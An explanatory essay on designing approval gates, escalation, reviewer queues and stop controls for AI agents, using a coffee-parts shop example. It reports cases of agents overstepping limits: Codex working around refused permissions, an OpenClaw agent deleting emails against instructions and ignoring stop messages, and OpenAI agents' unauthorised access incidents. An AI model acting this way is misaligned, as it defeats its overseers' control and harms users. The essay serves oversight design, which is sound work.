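A loading page is dull, so people would probably look at a payment request for longer. The phones were also primitive, and Oulasvirta and colleagues did not analyse errors. Still, people using the approval screens described earlier took about 33 seconds to judge a request from a summary of its consequences. In bursts of four to eight seconds, that would take about four to eight looks, and the reader would have to find her place again each time. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of only 2.8 seconds increased errors in a task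 with several steps.

The setting may therefore matter more than the device. Someone with a phone on a quiet train could be better able to review a request than someone at a desk with customers waiting. But a company that needs a simple rule can easily detect which device a person is using, while it can hardly detect their setting at all.

There is better evidence that notifications disrupt what a person is already doing. Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015), in *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, found that notifications hurt performance on a demanding task about as much as using the phone did, even when people left the phone alone. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports a newer experiment with 180 students in which each notification slowed responses for about seven seconds. The effect was strongest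 in students who believed the messages were their own.

In *An Analysis of the Effects of Smartphone Push Notifications on Task Performance*, notifications made people at risk of overusing their phones faster and less accurate, but made no significant difference to the others. None of these experiments measured how well people judged the notification itself, so they mainly support sending the owner one batch of requests at a convenient moment instead of four separate alerts. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* suggests holding notifications until someone has finished what they are doing on the phone but still has it in hand.

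### A payment that changed overnight

A stale approval is one used after the facts it rested on have changed. Suppose that on another night the agent tries to pay €9,800 to a supplier's usual account. The amount is above the owner's limit for automatic payments, so the payment waits for her approval.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23:00 | The agent proposes the payment, and the software writes a request with the account on file |
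| 02:00 | The supplier's page for customers lists a new bank account |
| 07:30 | The owner opens the request from 23:00 on her phone and approves it |
| 07:31 | The payment program acts on her approval |

The outcome at 07:31 depends on how the program finds the account. If it looks the account up at the last moment, the money goes to a new account the owner has never seen. A bound approval prevents this because the order no longer matches what she approved. If the program kept the old account, the order still matches and the binding check passes, but the money goes to an account the supplier may have closed. Neither account is safe to pay until somebody finds out whether the supplier really made the change.

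Both an approval and the request for it need a time limit. In the opinion piece *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky suggests that permission for a narrow action might last five minutes. That would protect the owner if she approved a payment at 23:05 for the program to make on Friday. It wouldn't help at 07:31, because the program used her approval within a minute and the facts had already changed while the request was waiting. When a request expires, the software should replace it with a new one based on current records.

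How long a request can safely wait depends on how often the relevant facts change. If they change at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of at least one change in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If a supplier changes its bank account once in five years, the chance that it does so during the eight and a half hours from 23:00 to 07:30 is about 1 in 5,000. If colleagues change the shop's code every ten hours on average, the chance that it changes in that time is 57%. A request to publish new code therefore goes out of date much faster than a request to pay a bill.

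But time limits are a crude protection, because the supplier's account could change a minute after the request appears. The program should also recheck the conditions just before it acts. When it writes the request, it can record that the invoice is unpaid, that the account matches the supplier's current details and that the company has enough money. At 07:31 it checks all three again and holds the payment if any has changed. This only protects against changes that somebody thought to list. If the parts on the invoice turned out overnight to be faulty, the owner would want to know before paying, but a program that checks only these three conditions would still pay.

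At the top of the request, the owner also needs a short summary of what has changed: "Since 23:00, the supplier has listed a new bank account. The invoice is still unpaid." The software should write this from its records and mention only changes that could affect her decision, or she will learn to skip it.

The delay is another reason for the request to quote her original instruction. The review *Smartphones and Cognition* reports that people make many more errors in resuming a task if the interruption lasts longer than 15 seconds. That research concerns people resuming their own tasks, and the owner may remember even less because she returns after a night's sleep to a task her agent was doing.

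### What a face scan proves

Some companies add a fingerprint or face scan to approvals. A match means that the scan resembles the one on file. A liveness test adds some evidence that the scan came from a living person and not a photograph. Neither check shows whether the owner read the account number before approving.

Gervais describes how technical standards distinguish a user's presence from her intent to identify herself. Under WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with a device or security key, a touch is enough to establish that a user is present. NIST warns that a phone's camera can capture someone's face during ordinary use, so it also requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button. That action shows only that she meant to identify herself. Whether she agreed to a particular payment depends on what the screen showed her, and she may not have understood it.

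*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) illustrates why a face scan can confirm that someone is present but not that they understand the work they are approving. In this experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that was easy to overlook. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how their bodies responded. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

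A scan or a tap on a security key can still prevent the agent from approving its own payment and make it harder for a stranger with the owner's phone to approve one. IBM also presents the tap as proof that a specific person authorised an action. That proof would help an investigator after a loss, but it doesn't make the owner more likely to notice a fraud. If the request never showed her the new account, she may be blamed because of that record for a fraud she couldn't have caught.

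### Idle agents and switched-off prompts

The best argument for phone approval is that people may do something worse without it. Jim Beno, the founder of Agent Approve, says that a developer who steps away from the computer leaves the agent idle, while one who turns off the permission checks to avoid this risks losing files. His argument is reasonable, even though he sells an app that solves this problem.

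Suppose that approvers detect a share *d*ₚ of harmful requests on a phone and *d*ₖ at a desk. If a company allows approval only at a desk, some people will switch the gate off, and a share *u* of harmful requests will run with no check. Phone approval then stops more harm when

*d*ₚ > (1 − *u*) × *d*ₖ.

If people catch 60% of harmful requests at a desk and 40% on a phone, allowing phone approval is safer once more than a third of harmful requests would otherwise run without approval. Nobody has measured these rates. People do switch approval prompts off, but Anthropic's figures on Claude Code don't show how many of them would have been willing to answer prompts on their phone.

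The comparison also leaves out other options, such as an automated reviewer or an agent that asks its questions before the owner leaves. But a company that makes her wait until she is back at her desk to approve anything, even when the checkout is broken, gives her a reason to turn off the approval gate.

### What to allow from where

A company can set stricter requirements for approving than for refusing, because a hasty refusal usually does less damage than a hasty approval. The rule below is based on the indirect evidence about phones and the damage each kind of mistake does. No experiment has tested it.

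| Answer | Where | Example from the coffee-parts shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, postpone, pause or stop | Anywhere, including a watch | Refusing the payment to a new account |
| Approve something that fits whole on the screen and that the company can undo | On a phone | Changing the price of a part, or ordering stock that she can cancel until noon |
| Approve anything else | At a desk | Paying a new account, emailing 300 customers or deleting records for good |

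A request "fits whole" only if all of it, including the evidence and any overnight changes, shows on the phone's screen without scrolling at the owner's usual text size. The software, not the agent, should decide whether a request qualifies, because the agent might leave out awkward facts and so make the request short enough to fit.

The owner also has to be able to undo the action when she next reaches her desk. If a stock order becomes final after ten minutes, she can't correct a mistake she made at the start of a train journey. This leaves fairly few approvals for the phone, since many actions that are easy to undo don't need a person's approval at all. Most of those left are questions about what the owner wants, such as whether to raise a price, and she can often answer them without looking anything up.

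Refusing a request should take only one tap and no face scan. The pause button should be tested from the phone before anyone relies on it, because a safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox could not stop it from her phone. Urgent actions that can't be undone are a harder case, and a company should decide in advance who can review them when the owner is away from her desk.

On the train, the owner can read the apology email and mark a sentence for the agent to change. She can also postpone the €6,400 payment, or refuse it if she already knows it is wrong. She waits until she is at her desk to send the email and call the supplier, because a dropped signal on the train could cut off the call partway through the account number.

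### An experiment with phones and desks

An experiment could separate the effects of the screen, the setting and the delay by varying all three. Researchers would randomly assign people to eight groups, which differ in whether they use a phone or a computer, whether they sit in a quiet room or do a second task that demands their attention, and whether they answer immediately or the next morning. Random assignment matters because people who approve by phone in ordinary life may also be busier or more careless.

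Each participant would run an imaginary shop, write the agent's instructions and then judge about 20 harmless requests and one harmful one. Everyone could open the same evidence, and the software would record whether they did. Participants should also be able to answer "not now", and the study should count those answers separately. Postponing the harmful request is a good response, so if phone users tend to do that, counting it as a miss would make phones look worse than they are.

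The researchers would need about 776 people, or 97 in each group, to pick up a fall in detection from 50% to 40% due to any one of the three changes, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. They would need about four times as many to find out whether a small screen does more harm when people are distracted, if that difference were the same size.

Requests that become harmful during the wait need a separate test. Tsipursky suggests showing employees a convincing purchase request, then quietly changing one of its terms to see whether they notice and whether the system cancels the old approval. Researchers could change the supplier's bank account overnight and show half the participants a line saying what had changed.

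If people in quiet rooms did as well on phones as on computers, companies could let them approve more from a phone when they have time to read. If delay caused most of the harm, making everyone wait until they are at a computer could be a mistake, and companies would do better to focus on keeping requests up to date.

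## Who is asked next, and what happens when nobody answers

If the owner of the coffee-parts shop is on the train when she is asked to approve a payment, she can postpone it because she will be at her desk within the hour. If she has the flu or is on a ten-hour flight, the same request may go unanswered all day. Someone else then has to decide, or the software has to act without a decision.

Escalation means passing a decision from the agent, or from one approver, to someone with more authority, time or knowledge. A company has to settle five things in advance: the trigger, the recipient, the time limit for an answer, the default if the limit passes, and a handover note with a summary of what has happened so far. For example, if the approver hasn't answered by 2 p.m. on Friday, when the €6,400 payment is due, the request could go to the office manager, who would have until 4 p.m. to answer.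 If he didn't answer either, the payment would stay on hold. He would learn from the handover note that the account is new and that nobody has phoned the supplier.

An agent can send an unanswered request to another person, but it should send on a refused one only if the note includes who refused it and why. Otherwise the agent could go from one person to the next until somebody says yes.

### What sets off an escalation

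*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe what a bank's agent may do and who takes over when it can't continue. In one example, an agent reviews alerts about suspicious trades. It closes low-scoring alerts itself and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern.

Those two triggers work differently. Ordinary software can reliably check whether a security is on a restricted list, but it will miss any danger that nobody thought to list. The unknown-pattern trigger could catch a danger nobody foresaw, but only if the agent notices that it doesn't recognise the pattern. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the weaknesses of language models. If a fraudster's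 email looks genuine, the overnight agent might copy the account number from it without any sign of doubt.

Vendors also influence how readily an agent asks for help. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A company should therefore use the agent's uncertainty as an extra trigger for asking a human, and still write rules for the dangers it can foresee.

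A trigger based on repeated refusals only requires the software to count them, so it needs no list of dangers and no agent that can judge its own confidence. But it takes effect only after the agent has tried several things it shouldn't do.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in all

When Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

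The two limits detect different problems. The reviewer wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. If those mistakes were independent, 20 of them would accumulate over about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could reach the higher limit by bad luck. The chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million, so when that happens, they almost certainly have a common cause. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. The limits also exist for a worse case, in which an overeager or compromised agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. A person who knows the systems has a good chance of telling which of these two causes is responsible.

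Sometimes there is no person to ask, for example when a script starts the agent at night. When Anthropic first described the rule, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the run continue.

Stopping the run and letting it continue both have drawbacks. If three mistaken blocks at 01:10 ended the run, the owner would wake up to unanswered customer email and unpaid invoices. If the run continues, a misbehaving agent gets more attempts. With a reviewer that misses 17% of unauthorised actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20, assuming the verdicts are independent. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real chances would be lower, but they still rise with every attempt.

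After the third block, a company's own software could remove the agent's access to payments and outgoing email until morning, while letting it continue with drafts and code. This would avoid both ending the run and ignoring the blocks.

### What a refusal rules out

A software practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using Codex to fix a fault, and it was supposed to ask before acting. After the practitioner refused several requests, Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do" and couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

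An agent that tries another approach after a refusal may have done nothing wrong. Developers want a blocked agent to look for another way to finish the job, since a single refusal would otherwise end hours of work. When Claude Code blocks an action, it returns an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Whether a new path is safer or just different depends on why the person refused. Salerno and colleagues contrast "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with a ban on any action that requires the password. An agent that finds the password in another file obeys the narrower refusal but defeats its purpose.

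The coffee-parts owner could run into the same problem when she refuses the €6,400 payment. The agent might propose two payments of €3,200 to the new account, or ask to add the account to the list of known suppliers. It might also propose paying the old account, which could be exactly what she wants. Her refusal should therefore let her choose what it covers:

- only this payment
- any payment to this account, whatever the amount or route
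- any payment to this supplier until she has spoken to them

The second option is a sensible default. The payment program can enforce it by rejecting the account number, so it doesn't matter how the agent interprets her answer. Broad refusals are harder to enforce when nothing like an account number identifies the forbidden result. For instance, no program can list every way of making a customer's data public, so a reviewer has to judge each new attempt against what she said. But if the agent reads her answer too broadly, it may leave every other supplier unpaid.

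Claude Code already interprets approvals narrowly. To clear a block by approving the action, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block because it doesn't say which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. Refusals last longer. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", Claude Code blocks deployments until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place.

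### Five defaults for silence

An approver who doesn't answer may be asleep, have a broken phone, or have seen the request and forgotten it. The software can't distinguish these cases, so what it does by default should depend on the action awaiting approval.

| Default | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent can manage without the action, or the request will soon be out of date | Installing an optional tool during a software test |
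| Hold | Delay is cheap and a mistake is hard to undo | Paying €6,400 to a new account |
| Continue with harmless work | The other work doesn't depend on the answer | Drafting replies to customers while the payment waits |
| Move to a safe state | Stopping halfway would do damage | Restoring the old customer records when a transfer to a new table stalls |
| Proceed | Waiting does more damage than a mistake would | Switching off card payments when the checkout charges people twice |

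Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action that would normally need permission, so the run never waits for an answer. Anthropic suggests it for automated software pipelines, where the agent's permitted actions are set in advance. According to *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide, developers can also pause an unattended run at an action and resume it once an outside system, such as an approval dashboard, has made a decision.

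An automated reviewer can also fail to return a verdict. If this happens with the server that checks actions for Claude Code, the software refuses the action, so that a broken reviewer doesn't let every action through. The software can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

An agent that continues with other work has to treat the held action as undecided. If it emails the supplier that the money is on its way, the owner can still refuse the payment, but she will have to explain the email.

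A safe state has to be ready before anyone needs it. Hsu and colleagues would require evidence that an agent working without approval can halt dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data and roll back changes. They argue that such an agent, if its safe state has passed tests, may be safer than one that relies on a slow or inattentive person. They offer no measurements, but the argument is plausible for the customer records, because the software can restore the old table in a minute and the owner might not wake up for hours.

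Proceeding without an answer is the hardest default to justify. For card fraud, there is no alternative. In another example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank's system approves or declines a card payment within milliseconds, far too fast for a person, but it can act only within rules set in advance. For slower decisions, the software should proceed when

*c* × *t* > *p* × *d* × *H*,

where *c* is the cost of each hour's delay and *t* is the expected number of hours until someone answers. As before, *p* is the chance of harm, *d* the detection rate and *H* the loss.

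Suppose the checkout starts charging customers twice at 3 a.m., losing about €40 an hour in refunds and goodwill. The owner will not see the agent's request to switch off card payments until 7:30, so waiting for her answer would cost about €180. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the agent has misread the fault, that a needless shutdown would lose €200 in orders, and that the owner would catch the mistake 80% of the time. Her review is then worth €8 (5% × €200 × 80%), so the agent should switch off card payments and tell her afterwards. By the same test, the software should hold the payment to a new account until she can review it, since a night's delay costs almost nothing.

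The formula doesn't account for attackers. If silence counts as approval, anyone who can keep the approver from answering can get an action through. A fraudster could send the email with the new account number just before a public holiday. A company should therefore let the agent proceed without an answer only on actions that reduce harm and are easy to reverse. It should choose those actions in advance and not let the agent decide that a matter is urgent.

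The time limit also depends on the damage. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter in a book on how the company keeps its services running, gives typical response times of five minutes for systems that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These times are based on how long a service may be down. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so it would miss the target if an engineer took half an hour to respond to an outage.

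The 2 p.m. trigger for the invoice follows from the same reasoning. The bank needs the order by 4 p.m., and the office manager may take an hour to see the request and another 20 minutes to phone the supplier and decide, so the request has to reach him by 2:40. Sending it at 2 p.m. leaves an extra 40 minutes in case the supplier's line is busy.

### Why backlogs grow suddenly

Passing on unanswered requests works only if the next person has time for them. Suppose one approver does nothing but review requests, which take her five minutes on average. She can handle 12 an hour, so ten or 11 would seem manageable. But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the review times also vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the average wait before she starts on a request is

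*s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of her time that the reviews take up. This is a standard result from queueing theory.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 17% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 31% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 56% |
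| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes | 75% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Increasing requests from 10 to 11 an hour more than doubles the wait, from 25 to 55 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long, 12.5 and 27.5 minutes, but the extra request would still more than double the wait.

A busy approver has almost no spare time to catch up. Suppose she can clear 12 requests an hour and 11 arrive. If she takes an hour for lunch, she comes back to 11 waiting requests, and the backlog then shrinks by only one an hour, so it lasts until the night. If six requests arrived each hour, she would catch up in about an hour. Requests from real agents may cause worse backlogs than randomly timed requests would, because one broken service can make all the agents ask for help at once.

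When requests back up, a veto rule also lets actions run without review. If the reviewer has 30 minutes to object and 11 requests arrive an hour, more than half of the actions run before she opens the request.

A reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less of each request. If she cuts her average review from five minutes to four, the wait at 11 requests an hour falls from 55 minutes to 11. The people waiting will notice the faster answers but not the harmful request she missed. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it.

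They recommend that companies set a maximum review load for each person and level of risk, and track how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. In the example, pausing the agents that send two of the 11 hourly requests cuts the wait to 15 minutes. A second approver on the same queue cuts it to less than two minutes, with each approver busy less than half the time. That idle time keeps the queue short, though managers may see it as waste.

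### Who is on call

Google has long had to decide whom to alert when a machine needs human attention. Its engineers take turns being on call, which means they must respond to urgent alerts, known as pages, within an agreed time.

Each page goes to one named person, the primary. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* gives two reasons: to interrupt as few people as possible, and to avoid the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes someone else will respond. Sending an approval request to a group chat of five managers risks the same problem. Many teams also have a secondary, who on some teams takes the pages the primary misses. Two related teams can serve as each other's secondary.

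Google limits a 12-hour shift to two incidents. It counts incidents rather than alerts because one fault can set off many alerts. An incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing it and writing a report, so two fill the shift. A typical day should have none. If the same fault sets off alerts every day, something else will probably break eventually and push the team over the limit. Google's *On-Call*, from a later book, repeats the limit of two.

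Google lets its engineers spend at most a quarter of their time on call. A primary and a secondary engineer are always on call, so a team at one site needs at least eight people. If two sites in different time zones share the work, with at least six people each, nobody has to work nights.

These numbers come from one company's experience, not from experiments, and an approval takes minutes rather than six hours. The method, dividing the time available by the time each request takes, is more useful than the numbers. If an approver can spare one hour of a shift and a request takes five minutes, the limit is 12 requests per shift. Related requests should be combined, so that she gets one question about a supplier's new account instead of one for each of its invoices. Requests that can wait for office hours shouldn't page anyone.

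Google also wants its engineers to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with a system become overconfident or lose confidence, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. A deputy who approves payments once a year, when the owner is on holiday, faces the same risk.

A company of twelve people can't keep eight of them in an on-call rotation. It can name a deputy for office hours and rely on defaults that do little damage at night.

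### Handing over a decision

Someone who has answered a page may not be ready to decide. Hsu and colleagues write that when an agent calls for help, the handoff is "where the risk resides", and they propose several ways to measure it. Time to acknowledgment ends when the person confirms that they have seen the request, and time to competent control ends when they understand the situation well enough to act. Information transferred covers what information reached the person. They would also record whether the agent asked at the right moment, whether its work was preserved and what it did during the delay. They report no results, so nobody yet knows what a good score would be.

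The first two measures can differ a lot. If a page wakes the owner at 02:40 and she taps "seen" a minute later, the log records a one-minute response. If she then needs 15 minutes to wake up fully and ten to read the evidence, she reaches competent control at 03:06. A company that rewards quick acknowledgments may get faster taps without getting better decisions. It could estimate the longer time by running a practice escalation and timing how long she takes to explain what the agent was doing and what would happen if she refused.

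Both measures start when an alert goes out, but the longest delay may come before that. In two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents, people learned what had happened days or months later. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. The other incident, on 18 June, involved access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

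In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did. Better monitoring could help a company learn sooner what its agents have done. For outsiders to hear sooner, the company needs a named person who must inform them by a fixed deadline, even if the investigation is incomplete.

For an ordinary request, much of the time to competent control depends on the note. Reid and colleagues recommend a readable format for work that one agent passes to another, which states the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. A person needs the same facts, as well as what others have already decided and what silence will do. The office manager's note on Friday might read:

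> The owner has not refused this request, but she has not opened it since Thursday evening. The request is to pay a €6,400 invoice to a new account. The account number came from an email, and nobody has confirmed it with the supplier, whose phone number is in the contract file. The agent has paid the other invoices. If you do not answer by 4 p.m., this payment will stay on hold and be late.

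## Stopping an agent that is already running

On Friday, the office manager can leave the supplier payment on hold because the agent hasn't sent it yet. An action that has already started is harder to deal with. Suppose the owner approves the apology email to 300 customers, and a few minutes later a customer thanks her for the discount code, which takes 90% off instead of the 10% she intended. The agent is still sending the emails, so she needs a way to halt it while it is running. This is called a stop control, or often a kill switch.

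The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but "stop" buttons can do different things.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Kind of stop | What it does | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Sends it a message telling it to stop | Everything, if the agent doesn't read or obey the message |
| Pausing | Starts no new steps but keeps the session open | The command under way, scheduled jobs and all of the agent's access |
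| Ending the process | Closes the agent's program | Other programs it started, jobs on a scheduler and work on other computers |
| Revoking credentials | Makes services reject the agent's passwords and keys | Programs that need no password, and orders a service has already accepted |
| Undoing | Reverses the changes | Messages that people have read and data that they have copied |

Ending the agent's process might not stop the discount emails. If the agent has already handed all 300 to the company's email service, the service will send them unless the owner cancels the batch there. She should also switch off the discount code in the web shop to limit the loss from emails that have already arrived.

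Closing a window often does not stop the agent running in it. Sessions started from Claude Code's overview screen keep running after the user closes the screen, so a user who no longer sees any activity could easily believe they have stopped. Claude Code also has one key combination that cancels the current response and another that ends background sub-agents, which are helper agents started by the main agent. The user must press the second combination twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic.

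OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps, has similar gaps. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, explicitly stopping one run also cancels its sub-agents, but commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running. If the owner instead restarts OpenClaw's central program, unfinished sub-agents can resume, except those she has explicitly stopped. People often restart software that misbehaves, and here that could resume the work the owner wanted to end. OpenClaw won't resume that work if she has since changed the shared password or token that authorised it.

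Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing is running when the owner looks. OpenClaw's scheduler stores jobs and wakes the agent when they are due. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shutting the laptop only postpones a scheduled task. If the task comes due while the computer is asleep, it runs when the computer wakes up, as Willison (2026) noted when the feature came out.

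A stop control should report what it has and hasn't stopped. OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error, and its chat stop command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. The owner can then deal with any that are still running.

Undoing the damage is separate from stopping the agent, and often requires choosing between remedies. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software update without knowing that an attacker has tampered with it. Someone could disconnect the computer from the network, roll back the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. Disconnecting the computer is quick but leaves the malicious program in place, while wiping the disk and changing every password is thorough but may take all day.

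In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted ones, even if they were somewhat less thorough. However, people often disagreed about which of two plans was better, and they were judging written scenarios rather than real losses. Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose between an agent's recovery plans. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the agent alone, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. An agent may therefore be useful for proposing repairs, but the owner should choose between them. For example, she might want to cancel the discount code, or to honour it for customers who have already ordered.

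### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of Yue's chat with the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue had to run to the Mac mini and end the processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents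 the keys to her emails*.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session outgrows that limit, the software condenses the earlier parts. The instruction to wait for her approval was in one of those parts and got lost. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which had never reached the limit.

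This is one person's account, supported by her screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report of it. Yue had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't readily explain why the agent continued, because her messages telling it to stop were new. They may have been waiting in a queue. Ordinary messages can't skip the queue or the model, but according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, a recognised command such as `/stop` skips both if an authorised person sends it alone. The surrounding software then ends the run without relying on the agent to comply.

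"Stop" by itself would reportedly have worked too, but PC Gamer points out that Yue never sent it alone. OpenClaw soon added more phrases. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw", "please stop" and an exact "do not do that", along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three orders would now match. The third, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the phrases in the notes, and a phrase still has to be the whole message.

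A longer list of phrases helps, but a frightened person shouldn't have to guess which words the software recognizes, and a button marked "Stop" removes the need to guess.

After the incident, the agent apologised and wrote the rule about asking first into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the agent still has to read and follow it. If Yue's mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no damage. A stop control likewise has to work on the software, the computer or the credentials, so that it takes effect even if the agent never reads its owner's messages.

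### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of actions an agent completes before a stop takes effect is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

exposure = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ᵈ + *t*ᵣ + *t*ₑ),

where *r* is the number of actions per second. The four times are how long a person takes to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and reach the control, and how long the control takes to work.

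Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. Its owner takes 60 seconds to notice, 30 to decide what to do, and 60 to run to the computer, and the software takes another ten to stop. The agent deletes 320 emails in those 160 seconds. These numbers are invented, but Yue's four messages alone span about three minutes.

| Change to the design | What it shortens or slows | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
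| None | Nothing | 320 |
| An alert after 20 deletions | Noticing, from 60 to 20 seconds | 240 |
| A written rule to stop first and investigate afterwards | Deciding, from 30 to 5 seconds | 270 |
| A stop button on the phone | Reaching the control, from 60 to 5 seconds | 210 |
| Software that interrupts the current step | Taking effect, from 10 seconds to 1 | 302 |
| All four of these | The total delay, from 160 to 31 seconds | 62 |
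| A limit of one deletion every ten seconds | The agent's speed, from 2 to 0.1 a second | 16 |

The speed limit does more than the four other changes combined, and it works when nobody is watching. A phone button can't help an owner who is asleep. If the agent starts deleting emails at 1 a.m. and its owner looks at 6:30, it can delete 39,600 at full speed, enough to empty many inboxes. Even one deletion every ten seconds would add up to 1,980 by then, so an overnight agent also needs a cap on the total. For example, the mail software could refuse every deletion after the twentieth until the owner allows more.

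The formula counts actions but doesn't measure how harmful each one is. The fraudulent €6,400 payment is a single action, and it would be complete before anyone could notice. A stop control limits the damage from a long run of small actions, but a single large action needs an approval gate.

### Emergency stops in factories

Factory engineers have had to define "stop" because a person's hand may be in the machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, each with a rough equivalent for agents.

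| Category | In a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | End its processes and revoke its credentials at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, which then goes off | Complete or reverse the current step, then end the processes and revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, which stays on | Pause, with the session and access intact |

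ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, accepts only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with power removed from the machine's actuators. By analogy, a pause button for an agent isn't an emergency stop, because the agent keeps the access it needs to do more harm.

Several other requirements of ISO 13850 would suit agents. The emergency stop must be available at all times and must override every other function. One human action sets it off, and the machine stays stopped until someone resets the control by hand. The reset must only allow a restart, and a separate command must start the machine. People also shouldn't have to work out the consequences before they press the button. An agent whose sub-agents resume after a restart would fail the requirement to stay stopped, unless its owner had used the explicit stop.

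An agent may act through a bank, an email service and a code repository, each on someone else's computers, so no single switch stops it everywhere. Revoking its credentials comes closest, but some services keep accepting an access token until it expires. If tokens last an hour, the stop could take an hour to take effect. Tokens that last five minutes would shorten that delay and add little inconvenience, since the software can renew them automatically until somebody stops the agent.

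The standard treats an emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protection, never a substitute. A company that removed its approval gates because it had a good stop button would be making the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

### When an abrupt stop does damage

Suppose the coffee-parts agent is adding 20% tax to the prices of 8,000 parts, and the owner ends its process after 3,000. The shop now charges too little for the other 5,000. If the agent later restarts from the beginning, it will add the tax to the first 3,000 a second time. This job is a small data migration, a conversion of stored records from one form to another, and leaving a migration half-finished can be worse than completing it or never starting it.

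Databases offer a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes in full or cancels. The agent could change all 8,000 prices in one transaction, so that stopping it before the end leaves the old prices in place. If a job is too large for one transaction, the agent could work in batches of 500 and record each batch as complete in the same transaction as its price changes. A stop would then cancel only the current batch, and the record would show where to resume.

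A transaction covers only changes inside the database. If the agent also emails customers about the new prices as it goes, cancelling the batch won't recall the emails. The agent should send them after the migration is complete.

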